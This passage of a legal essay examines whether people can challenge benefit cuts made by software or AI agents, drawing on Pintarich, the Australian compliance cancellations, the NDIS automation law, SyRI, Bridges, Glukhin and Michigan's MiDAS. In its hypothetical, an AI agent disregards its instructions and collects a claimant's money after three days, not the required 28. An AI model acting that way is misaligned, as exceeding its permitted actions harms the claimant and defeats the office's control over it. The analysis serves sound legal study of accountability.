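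The result need not be bad for Ms A, however. Pintarich wanted a decision to exist because the letter was in his favour, whereas she wants there to be none. If nobody decided to suspend her benefit, then arguably she is still entitled to it, and the office has taken 5,600 euros without authority. If the office tried to block her appeal by arguing that there was no decision, it would give up its best defence to a claim for the money. Her difficulty would be practical, because she would probably need an ordinary court, with its costs and lawyers, instead of a benefits tribunal. In Australia she might also have to find a responsible person, since the constitutional right to challenge federal action in the High Court is a right to proceed against "an officer of the Commonwealth".

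### Treating the computer's output as an official's decision

Legislatures usually settle this question with a statute that lets an official arrange for a computer program to make decisions and deems the program's output to be the official's own decision. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does this for the Secretary of the employment department. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies. By 2024 there were 46, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) for the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. They complain that Parliament has added the provisions piecemeal, many without any safeguards.

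Deeming gives a claimant a decision with a date and an author, which Pintarich lacked, but it does not show that anybody weighed what the statute required them to weigh. The deemed decision can still be lawful if the statute requires a payment to stop once income passes a ceiling, because then there is nothing to weigh. But if the statute lets an official choose whether to stop the payment, a program that stops every payment has not made that choice.

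A one-word change in the law affected how Australia's employment department and its benefits agency, Services Australia, had to decide whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment. Australian jobseekers on income support must search for work and attend appointments. Until April 2022, if someone repeatedly failed to do so without a reasonable excuse, the Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who had rejected a person's excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The government's example was a jobseeker who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

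Nobody changed the software after the amendment. According to the Ombudsman, an official at Services Australia would decide whether the excuse was good enough and record the failure, and the system would then cancel the payment automatically. The employment department explained that it had expected no change because the amendment was supposed to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff had assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording.

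The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. According to a second report on the same system, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 985 cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Each person lost four weeks of income and had to apply again. Of those affected, 46% were First Nations people, compared with an average of 16% of the employment service's users over roughly the same period, and 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. The system also cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section after the department had ordered a pause.

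An Ombudsman's opinion does not bind a court, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) records that both agencies accepted the recommendations. By December 2025 the department had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman still found the scheme unfair, because people who wanted more had to find old evidence to correct the agencies' error.

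These cancellations differ from Pintarich's letter because the Ombudsman treated them as decisions, made unlawfully. A jobseeker could have appealed, but it is much less clear that one would have known to. The software had hidden the omission even from the agencies' own quality checks, and the Ombudsman found that the letters explained penalties too poorly for people to understand them. A human did consider each person's excuse, but nobody considered the cancellation itself. An office that adds an official to an agent's workflow could easily make the same mistake, if the official approves the agent's finding that Ms A had undeclared income and the agent then suspends her benefit without anyone considering whether it should.

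In response, the government set aside $44 million, largely for human decision-makers who would consider individual circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma against welfare* (2026).

### A law that automates discretion

The same government has tried to solve the problem for disability support by changing the law. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. A bill introduced in May 2026 proposed to let the chief executive of the agency that runs it use computer programs even where the law calls for a discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly permitted automating discretionary decisions.

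The bill is now law as the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*, Act No. 66 of 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The disability newsletter abilityNEWS (2026) reports that it received assent on 20 August and that its first provisions took effect a week later.

The Act stops short of abolishing the mental test, though on its face it seems to. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that before a program may handle a question involving judgement, the chief executive must publish an instrument listing particular circumstances and the answer that must always follow from them. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case outside the list goes to a person.

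The department's example is a claim for cheap equipment. A program could approve it if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Whether a claim arrived before a deadline is a matter of dates, but the law might require the chief executive to be "satisfied" that the claim meets the rules, which is a state of mind. The chief executive, not the program, forms that state of mind, once and in advance, for every claim of that type.

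That arrangement would otherwise be legally awkward. Administrative law has long objected to officials who bind themselves to a rigid policy and refuse to consider the individual case, because Parliament gave them discretion so that they would consider it. The Act permits this in the listed circumstances. Whether that is harmless depends on which circumstances are listed and whether an unusual fact could matter in a case that matches them. For example, a claim may clearly be late, but the claimant may have been in intensive care.

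An action taken by a program counts "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own, so existing rights of review still apply, but the Act does not add a right of review where the law allowed none. The chief executive may replace a result that is not "correct or preferable", and any notice that the law requires must tell the person that a computer program took the action. Failing to give that information does not invalidate the action, and neither does failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program acts within the law, although the action may be invalid for other reasons.

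Brennan and colleagues argued that nobody could seek an internal review, since only the chief executive can substitute a new result and the scheme's rules bar decision-makers from reviewing their own decisions. The department's memorandum answers most of this argument, because the Act lifts that bar for decisions that a program made. Their other objection still holds, since only the chief executive can substitute a result, the Act sets out no procedure for requesting this, and the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day.

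They also objected that a minister can extend automation to any other provision of the scheme by legislative instrument. For provisions that involve judgement, the minister need only be satisfied that this is "appropriate", though Parliament can strike the instrument down. Brennan and colleagues point out that the Senate's scrutiny committee and the parliamentary human rights committee had both raised concerns about automated discretion in earlier legislation. This bill's approach to automation changed only slightly. In July, the House of Representatives added a duty to publish certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review of the whole package in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The department's *Final changes to the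 NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises Senate amendments and includes none to the automation provisions.

The department's less conspicuous point in the memorandum, that some provisions are "self-executing", may matter more in the long run. Under such a provision, the outcome follows directly from the law and the chief executive decides nothing, so a program that carries it out needs no authorisation. A legislature could therefore avoid the debate by writing that a benefit ceases when undeclared income exceeds a certain amount. There would then be no decision for a tribunal to review, even if a person did the work, and a claimant would have to argue in court that the facts never triggered the rule.

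### The German exclusion of discretion

Germany's rule is much stricter. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the room courts leave an authority in applying vaguer standards, such as a candidate's suitability for a post. Australia's NDIS Act also keeps open questions for people, but it lets the chief executive turn part of a discretion into fixed rules and automate that part, while section 35a leaves the whole power with an official.

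It is also easier to identify something to challenge under German law. An administrative act is defined by its function, which is to regulate an individual case with direct legal effect outside the administration, and courts read a notice as a reasonable recipient would understand it. This is close to Kerr's test. An agent that exceeded section 35a would most likely have produced an unlawful act, which the recipient could contest, rather than no act.

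But section 35a would not protect Ms A if she lived in Germany. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to most social benefits, which have their own procedural code. Section 31a of that code permits fully automated acts as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and it contains no rule on discretion. It requires an office that uses automation to consider significant facts that the person has supplied and the automatic process would miss. Ms A's account of her brother's transfers would have been such a fact if anyone had asked her for it before the agent acted. Article 22 of the GDPR applies alongside both rules.

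### What Ms A could challenge

If a court applied the *Pintarich* majority's test without any deeming provision, Ms A would probably have no decision to appeal against, though she could sue for her money. Under Kerr's test she would have several, because the letter, the suspension and the debt all look official to anyone who receives them, and the office sends such letters every day. She might not be able to separately challenge the finding that the transfers were wages, because Australian courts have generally required a final or operative decision rather than a conclusion reached on the way to one. But she could challenge the suspension on the ground that the finding was wrong.

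A deeming provision like section 6A would give her an appeal against the Secretary. The jobseekers' cancellations suggest that her strongest ground would be that nobody considered whether to suspend the benefit or recover the debt, which she can argue if the law says the office "may" do so. If the law says "must", she has to show that the agent got the facts wrong. She can, since the transfers were not wages, but arguing that a clerk would have been more lenient would not help her.

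If the NDIS Act were extended to welfare benefits, it would help her more than its critics might expect. A program can hardly detect whether a regular transfer from a relative is a wage, so the office could not lawfully leave that judgement to the agent. The published lists rule out an open-ended agent. But this protection depends on someone classifying the question as one of judgement. If the office called it plain fact-finding, it would need no list and would only have to take reasonable steps to keep the program within the law.

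A deeming clause may not apply when the agent breaks its instructions and collects after three days instead of 28. The NDIS Act treats a program's action as the chief executive's own if the program took it "under an arrangement" the chief executive made in writing. An office might argue that an early collection was not under the arrangement, and so was nobody's decision. International lawyers answered the same argument by holding states responsible for officials who exceed their orders, but a deeming clause contains no such rule unless the drafters add one. A court could reasonably read "under an arrangement" to cover everything the program does while the arrangement is in force, since the clause is meant to preserve accountability. The result would be the same under Kerr's test, even without the clause, because Ms A would have received the same official letter whether or not the agent followed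 its instructions.

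## Whether the law has set limits on what the machine may do

Once Ms A has shown that the state took her money and has found a tribunal that will hear her, the welfare office has to justify what it did. Under the European Convention, the interference must be "in accordance with the law" and proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim without burdening the person more than the aim warrants. Article 8, which protects private life, applies to the agent's search of her bank records. The right to property in the First Protocol covers the suspended benefit and the emptied account. Its requirements are much the same, though worded differently.

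### How the legality test limits discretion

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, two English High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), set out the first test in detail. The state must point to some basis in national law. People must be able to find that law and foresee, to a reasonable degree, how it could affect them. A police force's published policy can count as law if it operates within a legal framework and there are effective ways to enforce it. The law does not have to cover every eventuality, but courts expect more precision as the intrusion becomes more serious.

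For an AI agent, the most important part of the test concerns discretion. In *Gallagher*, a 2019 UK Supreme Court case about criminal records, Lord Sumption said that the scope of a power must not in practice be "dependent on the will of those who apply it". The European Court of Human Rights had already applied the same idea in *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), which concerned stop and search powers under terrorism law. The Court found a violation because officers needed no suspicion and could act on a hunch. In *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), it condemned a system of secret files because the law did not limit what the intelligence service could record, about whom, when, or how long it could keep the information.

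These cases all involved human officials. In *Gillan*, the Strasbourg Court found a violation because the power lacked criteria, and it did not need to find that any officer had acted out of malice. This weakens an argument a welfare office could make from Lord Bingham's opinion in the same case, when it was before the House of Lords. He described arbitrariness as officials acting on whim, caprice, malice or predilection, and the office could argue that an AI agent has none of these and so cannot act arbitrarily. But an agent told to find undeclared income has about as much guidance as those officers had, and no rule led it to treat 400 euros a month from a brother as a wage. No court has yet applied the test to discretion exercised by a model, but doing so would require only a small extension of the Strasbourg Court's reasoning.

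Lord Sumption pointed out that a rule requiring the same action in every case does not give anybody too much discretion, although it may be disproportionate. In *Gallagher*, the majority accepted that the disclosure rules were in accordance with the law but held two of them disproportionate. Older automation, which followed fixed rules, therefore tended to help the state on legality and hurt it on proportionality. An AI agent can fail both tests because it reintroduces discretion, but an official no longer exercises it.

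### SyRI and the secret risk model

Among decided welfare cases, the closest to Ms A's is about Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. According to the Hague District Court (2020), two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, would ask the social affairs minister to run a project, usually covering one neighbourhood. They could pool 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, pensions and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would fall outside these categories.

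A processing agency combined the files, replaced names with codes and checked them against a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for the less probable ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a fixed threshold. Government examples of warning signs included a bank balance that had grown very quickly in a year, and two claimants who lived together but were registered at different addresses. The agency then decoded the flagged records and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed false hits and decided who was worth investigating. The minister could keep the resulting "risk report" for up to two years. A report could not be the sole basis for a sanction. The law did not require anyone to tell people that a report about them existed, although they could ask to see the register.

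A coalition of civil society groups challenged the legislation and won under Article 8. The court agreed with the government that welfare fraud was a serious problem, that the state should use new technology against it, and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. But it found the legislation disproportionate, chiefly because the government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour.

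That refusal left the court without information it needed to assess proportionality. The judges could not verify the government's claim that the model was a simple decision tree, or tell whether the indicators really pointed to fraud. A person named in a risk report could hardly defend herself without knowing what had counted against her. Nor could anyone rule out that the model was linking fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, a real concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The analysts' review did not solve this, since how they made the final selection was also secret. The court also objected that each participating body assessed only whether its own data were necessary, and that no independent body assessed the whole project before it began.

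The court found that the state had given no one the means to tell whether the model was inaccurate or biased. It did not find that the model was either. This reasoning applies strongly to an AI agent. The Dutch government could have published its indicators and chose not to, whereas an office with an agent could publish the goal, the instructions and the permissions and still be unable to list the indicators the agent relies on, because nobody wrote them. The court did leave open the possibility that further legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into a model. Independent testing before and during use is the obvious candidate, though the court did not say how much would be enough.

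SyRI is weaker authority on some other points. The court did not decide whether the legislation was accessible and foreseeable, so the case concerns proportionality rather than legality, although the two tests overlap. It held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, but did not decide whether producing one was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also left open whether the legislation violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and it declined to order the government to disclose the model. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the ruling is final. However, it is a first-instance judgment and does not bind courts elsewhere.

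### Who is on the watchlist and where the cameras go

British courts have mostly considered the discretion of police officers who use live facial recognition. The software converts each passing face into a set of numbers, compares it with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and deletes the numbers almost at once if nothing matches. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought a case after he was twice near South Wales Police's cameras in Cardiff. The Divisional Court held in 2019 that scanning a face interferes with private life even though the data last for an instant and no officer sees them. The same reasoning applies to the agent's reading of Ms A's bank statements.

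Bridges lost at first instance but won in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The court identified "two critical defects" in the national framework: it did not require local police policies to define who could be on a watchlist, and it gave no guidance on where forces could put the cameras. The force's own policies left both choices largely to individual officers, so the interference was not in accordance with the law. Bridges succeeded on three of five grounds (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020) but lost on proportionality because the court thought the effect on him was slight.

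One of the successful grounds was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had never checked whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons the court understood, but the police could not delegate their duty. Having officers review every match did not satisfy the duty either, because it concerns the process an authority follows and because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The court did not find that the software was biased, and the duty applies regardless of intent.

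A British welfare office would therefore have to investigate its agent before using it. It might find that the agent mistakes family support for wages more often in communities where relatives pool their money across households. Because the duty continues after the agent is in use, the office would need to investigate again when the supplier changed the model. The duty is among the most practical protections in the case law, but it comes from British equality law, and the European Convention contains no exact equivalent.

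The High Court considered live facial recognition again in 2026. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras in London matched Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson even though they doubted the match, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He brought a claim with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force then rewrote its policy, and the court ruled only on the new version. The force paid Thompson a settlement, so no judge decided whether the stop was lawful.

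The new policy allows live facial recognition cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and to find someone when police have specific intelligence that the person is nearby. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the force divides London into small hexagons and treats a hexagon as a crime hotspot if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the local command area. The policy links each watchlist to the offences that make a place a hotspot, and an officer must assess proportionality before every deployment. A match must not automatically lead to a stop.

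Holgate and Farbey upheld the policy. The claimants' expert, a professor of operational research, had calculated that the rules on crime hotspots would let the police put cameras in 85% of London, or 62% on a later estimate. The judges found these figures unhelpful because a power can be broad without being arbitrary if rules constrain its use. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes the rules here as "interlocking and cumulative". The Administrative Court Blog's *In Accordance With Law* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong on this central point, on both authority and principle.

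A government defending an agent could use the court's treatment of "operational experience". The claimants said the phrase was too vague to help define a hotspot. The judges answered that it meant the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, not one officer's intuition. A welfare office might argue that a model trained on thousands of old files likewise contains the office's collective experience. The comparison is weak, though, because under the police policy experience helps answer only one defined question, whether an area's crime rate is in the top quarter, and other rules then determine what officers may do there. Ms A's agent, by contrast, decided what evidence mattered, what it meant and what to do about it.

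Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, from a barristers' chambers whose members acted for the police, concludes that authorities with detailed, careful policies will find their processes easiest to defend. That advice is sound for software whose users read the policy and answer to a superior. The case is less help on proportionality, which the claimants chose not to challenge, and on race discrimination, which the judges said they had "no more than faintly asserted". The court also refused to consider permanent cameras, like those in Croydon, because it regarded their future effects as speculation.

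Big Brother Watch says that Thompson is seeking to appeal and that the force scanned 4.2 million faces in the year before the ruling. Legislation may change the law before the case is over. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, announces new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police technology.

### A protester in the Moscow metro

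Strasbourg's leading judgment on facial recognition, *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), shows that even detailed rules may not be enough. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist holding a banner about the case. Police found pictures on a public Telegram channel, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not notifying the authorities of a one-person demonstration.

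The European Court strongly doubted that Russian law met the legality test, because it let the authorities process biometric data in connection with the administration of justice without meaningful limits. But the Court decided the case on necessity. Glukhin had protested peacefully and his offence was minor, so the Court found that using such intrusive technology to find him was incompatible with a democratic society. A well-drafted statute would not have changed that finding. The Court also said that states using facial recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live systems.

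Glukhin could not prove how the police had identified him, and Russian law did not require them to record or disclose their use of facial recognition. The Court accepted his claim that they had used it, noting how quickly they had found him and that the government offered no other explanation. A court could draw a similar inference against a welfare office that keeps no usable log of what its AI agent did, at least when the claimant has no other way to prove her case.

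### Three rulings on systems that change their own rules

None of the software in these cases chose its own methods. Three other European courts have considered systems that might, and their reasoning is the closest the law has come to addressing AI agents.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set such a limit in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about an EU directive on air passenger records. Airlines send the records to national police units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. It added that such technology could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged somebody. The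 officer who has to review each match would then be unable to check the reasons for it, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers cleared at least five out of every six people flagged by the existing systems.

France's Constitutional Council reached a similar result in decision 2018-765 DC, on a law allowing public authorities to base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. Senators objected that officials would be giving up their power to assess each case. The Council upheld the law because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. But it held that an authority must control the algorithm and the way the algorithm develops, so that it can explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. Algorithms "capable of revising by themselves the rules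 they apply", without the authority's control and approval, cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

In February 2023 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg letting the police analyse their combined databases violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of her data. The laws allowed very intrusive analysis without setting a sufficiently high threshold for its use. Hesse was already using Palantir software for this. Like the judges in The Hague, the Court examined what the legislation permitted and not only what the police were currently doing, and it found that the wording covered self-learning systems. It warned that such systems could drift away from their human programming and become so hard to follow that the state lost control of them. It allowed their use in policing only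 with special procedural safeguards.

The German judgment is also the most specific about who must write the rules. The legislature itself must set the essential limits on data and methods. It can leave technical detail to the administration, but must then ensure that officials set out the decisive criteria "in abstract and general form", document them reliably and publish them.

### Does an AI agent revise its own rules?

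Together, these rulings seem to support an argument against using AI agents for this kind of work:

1. The state may interfere with a person's rights only on criteria that people have set in advance.
2. A system that changes its criteria without human review no longer applies the ones that people set.
3. An AI agent is such a system.
4. The state therefore may not let an AI agent interfere with anyone's rights by itself.

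The first premise is stronger in EU and French law than in human rights law generally. The Court of Justice was interpreting one directive and relied heavily on the word "pre-determined", so another EU law without that word might not contain the same ban. However, the Court based its point about remedies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies whenever states implement EU law, so that point could extend to welfare systems that fall within the scope of the GDPR. The French rule covers all individual administrative decisions, including those on welfare, but only in France. The German Court called for safeguards rather than a ban, and its case concerned secret analysis by the police, not benefits. The Strasbourg court has never required the law to set criteria for every decision. As the facial recognition cases show, it accepts some discretion as long as the law limits it.

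The second premise is sound but narrower than it looks, because all three courts were concerned with changes that nobody checks. A system that learns from last month's cases could still be lawful if officials examined and approved each new version before using it.

The third premise, taken literally, is often false. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, are normally fixed after the supplier trains it and do not change while the model is processing claimants' files. The welfare office could truthfully tell a court that the model that processed Ms A's file on Tuesday was identical to the one that processed her neighbour's on Monday. If the rulings covered only systems that update themselves, many agents would fall outside them.

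Some agents do change in a relevant way, though. An agent may keep notes from one case to the next to work faster. If it records that transfers from relatives usually turn out to be wages, and consults that note when it opens Ms A's file, it has written itself a rule that nobody at the office approved, even though its weights are fixed. The supplier may also replace the model. A person decides to do that, but the French Council required control and approval by the authority responsible for the decisions, so an update that the office never examined would not meet the requirement.

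The more serious difficulty is that nobody has set the agent's criteria, and this is true even of an agent with no memory and a model that never changes. The office cannot say in advance how much a regular payment date will count towards a finding of wages, or whether the word "care" in the bank reference will count against it, and a small difference in a file may produce a different result. The French Council upheld algorithmic decisions because an authority had defined the rules and criteria beforehand. That reason does not apply to an agent with an open-ended goal, even if the Council's ban on self-revising algorithms does not cover it. Such an agent also lacks the predetermined criteria that the passenger directive calls for.

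The legality test has never required anyone to predict each decision. The law has always tolerated human caseworkers whose criteria nobody can read and who may disagree about the same file, and defenders of AI agents can argue that agents are no different. But the test has never relied on the caseworker's judgment alone. Courts have accepted official discretion where public rules narrowed it and supervisors could enforce those rules. In *Gillan*, neither condition was met, and the state lost. An AI agent can meet the same standard only if the office using it can make the rules effective. That is harder when the rules are instructions written in ordinary language because, as Mukherjee and Chang observed, it is difficult to predict how closely an agent will follow them.

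The case law therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the state may not let an agent choose the criteria for taking something away from a person. It does not show that the state may never use an agent to interfere with rights. The narrower conclusion is an inference, and it is strongest in France, where the Council's reasoning covers ordinary administrative decisions.

### What a statute for Ms A's agent would have to contain

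In Ms A's case, the office has only a general power to recover overpayments and a set of unpublished instructions. The English courts accept general police powers as a basis for photographing people in the street, but not for taking their fingerprints or entering their homes. A power to search somebody's bank records and withdraw her money should need at least as clear a legal basis as fingerprinting her or entering her home. The statute would therefore have to expressly authorise suspension and collection, and make clear that software may carry them out.

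The law would also have to limit the search. *Rotaru* and the SyRI judgment suggest that it should specify which records the agent may open, what must happen before the agent opens them, and how long the office may keep the results. Listing the records is harder for an agent that can follow any lead it finds than it was for SyRI, because the Dutch legislation at least named 17 categories of data. The office could deal with this by giving the agent access only to the listed sources.

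The most important clause would define undeclared income. It could provide, for example, that a payment counts as a wage only if it comes from a registered employer or the claimant has confirmed that it is one, and it should state whether gifts count. The agent could still gather statements and compare dates, but it could not decide on its own that a claimant's brother was an employer. The drawback is that an employer might pay wages through a relative, which an agent free to draw its own conclusions might catch and a list of criteria would not. The statute could let the agent refer such a case to an official without letting it suspend the benefit first.

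It matters where the 28-day wait is written. If it is in the statute or a published policy, the agent's collection after three days breaks the law's terms, and Ms A does not need to argue about proportionality. If it exists only as a software setting, she may never learn of it and would struggle to rely on it. It also matters how the office enforces the wait. Instructing the agent to wait is a weak safeguard, while a payment system that rejects any collection before the 28th day works whatever the agent does. Such a payment system also fits much better with the English judges' condition that there be effective means of enforcing a policy.

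Finally, the statute would need to address changes to the agent. It could require an independent body to test each version on realistic files, including files from groups whose finances the agent might misread, and forbid the office from installing any version that failed. It could also bar the agent from carrying notes between cases unless an official had approved them. If the office wanted to keep some warning signs secret so that fraudsters could not avoid them, independent testing would be its best answer to the SyRI judgment. A contractor's claim to commercial secrecy would be a weak answer, because the Court of Appeal did not accept that excuse in *Bridges*.

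Even with all this in place, the office could act disproportionately in a particular case. In *Čakarević v Croatia* (2018), the Strasbourg Court found that the authorities had violated a claimant's right to property by demanding that she repay unemployment benefit they had paid her through their own mistake. She had not been entitled to the money, but she had acted in good faith, was in poor health and had no income, and the demand put an excessive burden on her. A statute that let the agent empty a claimant's account without leaving her enough to live on would be open to the same objection. Ms A's claim is stronger, because the wages the agent set out to recover never existed.

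## Notice, reasons and a hearing when no person decided

Even under a statute that tightly limited the agent, the office could wrong Ms A by taking her money without first asking her about the deposits. The rules of fair procedure address that failure. They developed around officials who could write to a claimant, listen to her answer and change their minds.

### What fair procedure requires, and when it covers benefits

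Article 6 of the European Convention entitles people to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it to include the right to have access to a court, to see and answer the other side's evidence, and to receive a reasoned judgment. The paper from the Court's registry lists biased systems and unreasoned decisions among the Article 6 issues relevant to AI.

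The article applies to disputes about "civil rights and obligations" and to criminal charges. Benefits looked like a matter of public law when governments drafted those words, but the Court extended the article to social insurance in *Feldbrugge v Netherlands* (1986) and to non-contributory welfare in *Salesi v Italy* (1993). Article 14 of the ICCPR gives similar guarantees in a "suit at law", a term the Human Rights Committee interprets as including disputes over social security benefits in its General Comment No. 32 (2007).

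Both articles mainly regulate the tribunal that hears a dispute, so a welfare office need not be independent if the claimant can take her case to a body that is. That body must be able to reconsider the points that matter. In *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), a review board refused a woman's backdated claim for housing benefit because it did not believe her explanation for the delay. The board included councillors from the authority that would have had to pay. A court could check whether the board acted lawfully but could not decide for itself whether she was telling the truth, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Ms A's dispute is also about a simple fact, so she needs an appeal body that can hear her brother's evidence.

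Timing matters more in American due process law. A benefit that a statute entitles someone to is property, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments. The state had to notify claimants of its reasons and let them confront adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker had to state the reasons and evidence for the decision. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need and that the decisions rest mostly on medical reports. Ms A is much closer to the claimants in *Goldberg*, because she lives on her benefit and the office could only have learned what the deposits were by asking someone.

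### How Michigan's software found fraud

Courts have examined a system that took money from people without a human decision. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and until August 2015 the software alone decided many accusations of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described a process in which an automated flag led to an automated questionnaire, an automated finding and then collection.

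Two rulings from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, explain the steps. The court decided *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) at a stage when it had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. It decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023) after the parties had exchanged evidence, and the dissenting judge went through the software's logic in detail.

MiDAS compared benefit claims from the previous six years with what employers had reported. Because people claim benefits by the week and employers report wages by the quarter, the software divided each quarter's wages by 13. The dissenting judge gave the example of a woman who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would have recorded her as earning $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she had no work. The agency also accepted former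 employers' objections without question.

The software then sent her a questionnaire, which did not contain the word "fraud" or tell her what had looked wrong. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and, with eight answers to choose from, why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. MiDAS ignored a "no" to the first question. For the second, it recorded fraud if she chose "I needed the money" or answered that somebody else had filed or certified the claim. Four other answers, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding, and only "Other" took her out of the automated process. Failing to reply within ten days also counted as fraud, and according to a federal investigation, this produced most of the automated findings.

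Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency sent it to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped using. A fraud finding disqualified them from benefits and added a penalty of four times the sum they had received, with interest at 1% a month. By the dissenting judge's figures, $400 in benefits could become a debt of $3,232 in four years. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages. State auditors found that more than 90% of calls to the number on its notices went unanswered.

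The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports a full review of fraud findings that people had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% (about 34,000) of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had examined after the software raised the suspicion. A better-known figure, 93%, comes from an earlier check in which the state overturned findings in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

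These reversals concerned fraud. The agency said that in most of them, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The software was therefore better at spotting overpayments than the 85% suggests, but very bad at identifying intent, which it inferred largely from people's silence. Investigators seem to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but reviewers still rejected more than two in five of the findings that a person had seen.

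Under the European Convention, a penalty of four times the benefits would probably count as a criminal charge whatever national law called it, because its purpose is to punish. Article 6 would then require the state to inform the claimant promptly and in detail of the accusation. A questionnaire that never mentions fraud would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

### What the courts decided about MiDAS

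American officials are immune from damages claims unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit denied the Michigan officials this immunity on the due process claim, because the claimants had plausibly alleged that they lost property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. The officials argued that anyone could appeal, but the judges answered that people lost their right to benefits before any appeal, and that a later remedy is not enough when the loss results from an established state procedure.

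The officials also argued that no court had ever condemned the use of such software. The judges thought that accepting this would give officials "a roadmap for evasion", because they could use new technology to violate established rights. The court added that the officials could not blame MiDAS for the findings, because they had set it up, overseen it and enforced the results.

The district court then refused to let the four remaining claimants represent everyone else, because whether people had received notice varied from person to person. The evidence showed that none of the four had been drawing benefits when MiDAS flagged them. They lost tax refunds, wages or new benefits months or years later, after a 30-day period for objecting had expired. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted the two remaining officials immunity, because no earlier case had clearly ruled against that sequence, and it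 left open whether the questionnaires and notices violated the Constitution. The majority would have ruled the same way if staff had done everything by hand, though it agreed that letting a program make findings about a claimant's intent "does not make sense".

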